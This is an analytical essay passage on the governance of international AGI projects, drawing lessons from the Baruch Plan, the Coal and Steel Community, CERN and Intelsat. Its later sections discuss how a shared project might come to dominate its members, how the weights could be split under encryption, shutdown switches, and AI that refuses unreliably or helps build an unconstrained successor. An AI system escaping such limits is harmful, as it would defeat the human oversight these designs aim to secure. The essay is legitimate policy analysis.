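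But a plan that protected sovereignty better would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years and wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration was negotiating only for propaganda, and that the Soviet government had similar motives. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough.

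Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all doubted that the veto mattered much, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules. That is a good point about punishment, but in the authority's everyday work, a majority that decided where to build reactors could hold back a country's industry without any war.

Even if Baruch had conceded the veto, the Soviet Union would still have had to reveal its uranium and open its territory before the United States gave up any bombs. If the order had been reversed, the United States would have had to disarm before it knew what the Soviet Union was building. Distrust and the American monopoly seem enough to explain why neither government would go first. Concern for sovereignty made this plan less acceptable but was probably not decisive.

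### Joint bodies that states accepted

Within twenty years, governments had set up several joint bodies with real powers or valuable shared property.

| | Who decided? | How did votes count? | How could a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Coal and Steel Community, 1952–2002 | A High Authority of nine people independent of governments, with ministers' consent for some major decisions | One vote each in the High Authority; ministers' consent usually needed a majority that included a large producer, in practice France or West Germany | The treaty had no withdrawal clause and ran for fifty years |
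| CERN, the European physics laboratory, since 1954 | A council of the member states | One vote per state, although richer states pay more | After the first seven years, by notice that expires at the end of the next financial year |
| Intelsat, a satellite network, on its interim terms of 1964 | A committee of members, with an American company as manager | By expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent at the start | On three months' notice, after settling its share of existing contracts |

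The Coal and Steel Community went furthest in limiting its members' authority. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed it in 1950 to make war between France and Germany "materially impossible". Companies kept their mines and steelworks, but its High Authority could tax them, fine them and forbid cartels. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, refused to hand vital industries to a body he thought was responsible to nobody. West Germany had good reason to accept, because the Allies already controlled the Ruhr's industries, and the community replaced that control with rules that also bound France.

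Even so, the large members kept considerable power. When coal piled up unsold in 1959, the High Authority wanted to declare a crisis and limit production, but the ministers refused to consent.

CERN requires much less of its members. It does no military work and publishes its results, so a state that leaves loses access to the machines but not to the findings. Spain left in 1969, mainly because of the cost, and rejoined in 1983.

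Intelsat is the most useful comparison for a project with one dominant member. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recounts its history. The United States led in satellite technology and could have built a network alone. It wanted partners mainly because it sought influence in developing countries during the Cold War and needed other countries to build or permit the ground stations. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but realised they lacked the technology.

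Under the interim agreement, the American share of the votes could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent from other members, so the United States needed support from at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, this second requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it forever. The members agreed unanimously on most decisions.

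The other members accepted American control at the start in return for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent, and the American company later lost its role as manager.

None of these bodies required rivals to share control of a decisive weapon. The Soviet Union set up its own satellite network in 1971, and the American armed forces had their own satellites. These cases show that allies will accept joint institutions, sometimes on very unequal terms, but they offer much less evidence that the United States and China would.

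### Three designs for AI

The phrase "CERN for AI" refers to several plans, most of which would give scientists a public laboratory with computing power that only large companies can otherwise afford. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared a programme of European data centres big enough to train very large models to CERN. A laboratory of this kind would add to companies' work and need not restrict it, so member states would contribute money but give up little authority. If the laboratory built models that could help people make weapons, however, it could not be as open as CERN, and would have to keep secrets from the public and perhaps from some of its own members.

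A single multinational developer would be closer to the Baruch Plan. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.) Its members would enforce a moratorium on everybody else and share the benefits among themselves. As with the atomic authority, any large training run outside the consortium would be illegal whatever its purpose. The proposal leaves open how to persuade governments to agree, and getting their agreement was the hardest part in 1946.

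Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an "Intelsat for AGI" in more detail, with the caveat that many of the details are probably wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. The founders would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop AGI. China could join later as a non-founding member.

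Members would need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10^27 calculations, a thousand times the cap in the draft bans on superintelligence. Non-members that respected the same limit would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that exceeded it would lose all trade in AI.

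The voting rules are modelled on Intelsat's. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and countries that respect the training limit 10 per cent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies would get no votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, and the draft treaty requires two thirds of the vote for major ones, such as what values the AI should have or whether to amend the treaty. If votes are proportional to equity and companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have just over two thirds of the votes and could make major decisions alone.

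If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes. The United States would then hold 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5 per cent, of the vote, just enough to make major decisions alone. Forethought's main text avoids this by also requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight. The draft treaty omits that condition, which would be essential for the smaller members because without it the United States could rewrite the terms on which they had joined.

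The plan might appeal to an American government that rejects global governance, because nobody could outvote it on most questions. The plan would also share the cost and secure chip supplies. Forethought suggests that the allies could press the United States to join by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or to supply China, but acknowledges that many such demands are far from what governments would consider today. They would become more plausible if leaders thought AGI was close.

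### Who keeps the weights, the chips and the staff?

A state that leaves an ordinary treaty keeps its own property. In a shared AI project, the most valuable property might be a model that no single member owns. Forethought's draft gives the project ownership of its models but has no article on withdrawal. Under the default rules of treaty law, a member might therefore have no right to leave unless the others agreed, and nothing would settle what it could take with it.

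The weights are the hardest problem, because a departing member could secretly keep a copy. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder part of the key, so that unlocking them would take two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, that means six. The United States could not leave and unlock a stolen copy by itself. But if four founders left with their parts, the remaining five could not unlock the model either, unless the project had first issued new parts. Encryption also protects a stored model better than a running one, since a computer generally has to decrypt the weights to use them.

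Chips are easier to count but harder to move. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the founding countries split on hostile terms, each government would probably keep any working chips on its territory. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants expected much the same to happen with nuclear plants.

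Trained staff could go home or change employers, taking what they had learned with them. Since most leading AI companies are American, the United States would keep far more of this knowledge than Canada or New Zealand would. The Netherlands would be in a stronger position than its vote alone would give it, because it is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

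Europe has already divided up a jointly owned asset when a member left. Euratom, the nuclear organisation that European governments founded alongside the Common Market, formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium that its members use for civilian purposes. When the United Kingdom left both the EU and Euratom, the withdrawal agreement ended Euratom's ownership of the material on British soil. This was fairly easy because British operators already held the material and had the right to use it. Dividing a single stockpile in France would have been much harder.

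If an AI treaty let a departing member take a copy of the weights, a government could join, wait for a powerful model and leave with it. A departing member that got nothing, however, might suddenly lose AI that it relied on. A better compromise would be to pay the member for its share, as Intelsat did, and guarantee it the use of existing models for several years without giving it the weights. That guarantee would depend on the project's willingness to honour it.

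### A project stronger than its members

That willingness would matter even more if the project became more powerful than the governments that created it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this might happen. Whoever governs the project decides what its AI will obey. If the AI speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. Its governing board would then in effect be a world government, even if nobody had intended to create one.

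The argument depends on how fast AI improves and how far one project can pull ahead. Forethought thinks progress could also hit bottlenecks, competitors could catch up and existing governments could cope. But Baruch wanted his authority to be "the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge and development" so that it could detect misuse. Anyone who wants an AI project to police outsiders has a similar reason to want the project to be ahead of them.

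If the project did get that far ahead, a member's legal right to leave would give it very little protection. The member could withdraw its representatives and stop paying, but the project would still control technology on which its economy and defence depended. The exit argument depends on a departing state escaping the union's authority, but here the state would lose its vote and remain subject to the union's power.

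Forethought's main remedy is to make the first arrangement temporary, as Intelsat's was, and to divide control among several democracies so that no single leader could seize it. Forethought would also fix each country's share of the votes, because otherwise a member might gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

Sharing control probably makes the project safer for its members. It could also make the project more dangerous for outsiders because, as Forethought notes, a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to resist than one country.

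The promise to renegotiate is also weaker than the Intelsat precedent suggests. The United States agreed to give up control later because everyone expected its lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that the United States might be less willing to do the same if its lead in AI were growing. Yet the draft treaty doesn't require permanent arrangements to replace the first ones until five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever is sooner. Members who feared being overpowered would do better to insist on permanent terms before AGI, while the United States still needed their money and equipment.

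### Could a leading state promise restraint?

Outsiders would have the same fear about a project that the United States ran alone. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the American government could convince rivals that it would not destroy their independence ("trampling"), even if AI made this easy. They doubt that AI will give any country such an advantage. But a rival that expected the United States to gain one might attack first, so the United States could benefit from reassuring its rivals even if their fears are mistaken.

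An ordinary promise is unlikely to be enough. Breaking it would damage America's reputation, but a country that dominated the world might not care. Its leaders might also change, or develop new ambitions once they had the power to pursue them. A record of restraint under today's conditions is therefore limited evidence of how the country would behave later.

The paper uses a simple model to show which kinds of cost could make a promise believable. Suppose an aggressive government would gain *V* from trampling a rival and would pay a penalty *P* only if it did so. It refrains only if

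*P ≥ V.*

If the government gains 100 by breaking its promise and the penalty is 30, it comes out 70 ahead. If it instead gives up the 30 in advance as a gesture of goodwill, regardless of what it does later, it still ends up 70 ahead by breaking the promise and 30 behind by keeping it. Breaking the promise is still the better choice, so an aggressive government would willingly give up the 30 to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable.

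Alternatively, the United States could make trampling impossible by building AI systems that lacked the necessary abilities or always refused to use them against other countries. Patell and Guest find serious difficulties with this. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and a rival would have to be sure that the United States had no secret data centre running a different model. A harmless-looking system might also invent a technology that people could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits.

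They suggest several weaker measures that the American government could start soon. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Congress could tighten its oversight of covert action and of decisions to use force, and the Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes that rely on AI. None of these measures would stop a determined president. Together they might reassure a rival that was unsure about American intentions and only needed a reason not to attack, but they would do much less to reassure a government already convinced that the United States was about to dominate it.

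One of the more speculative proposals is for the United States to put chips in escrow by housing a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival's independence, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Forethought's plan to put half of the shared project's data centres outside the United States and give the other founders shutdown switches would have a similar effect.

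Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, since a penalty that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country made much richer by AI. Choosing a host country is also difficult. A weak country might be unable to stop the United States from taking the chips back, and a strong one could use them to pressure the United States in an unrelated dispute.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would now give up its sovereignty in such a fundamental way, and they are not sure it should. If it did, the commitment would be most credible early on, while the host could still destroy the chips before American forces reached them.
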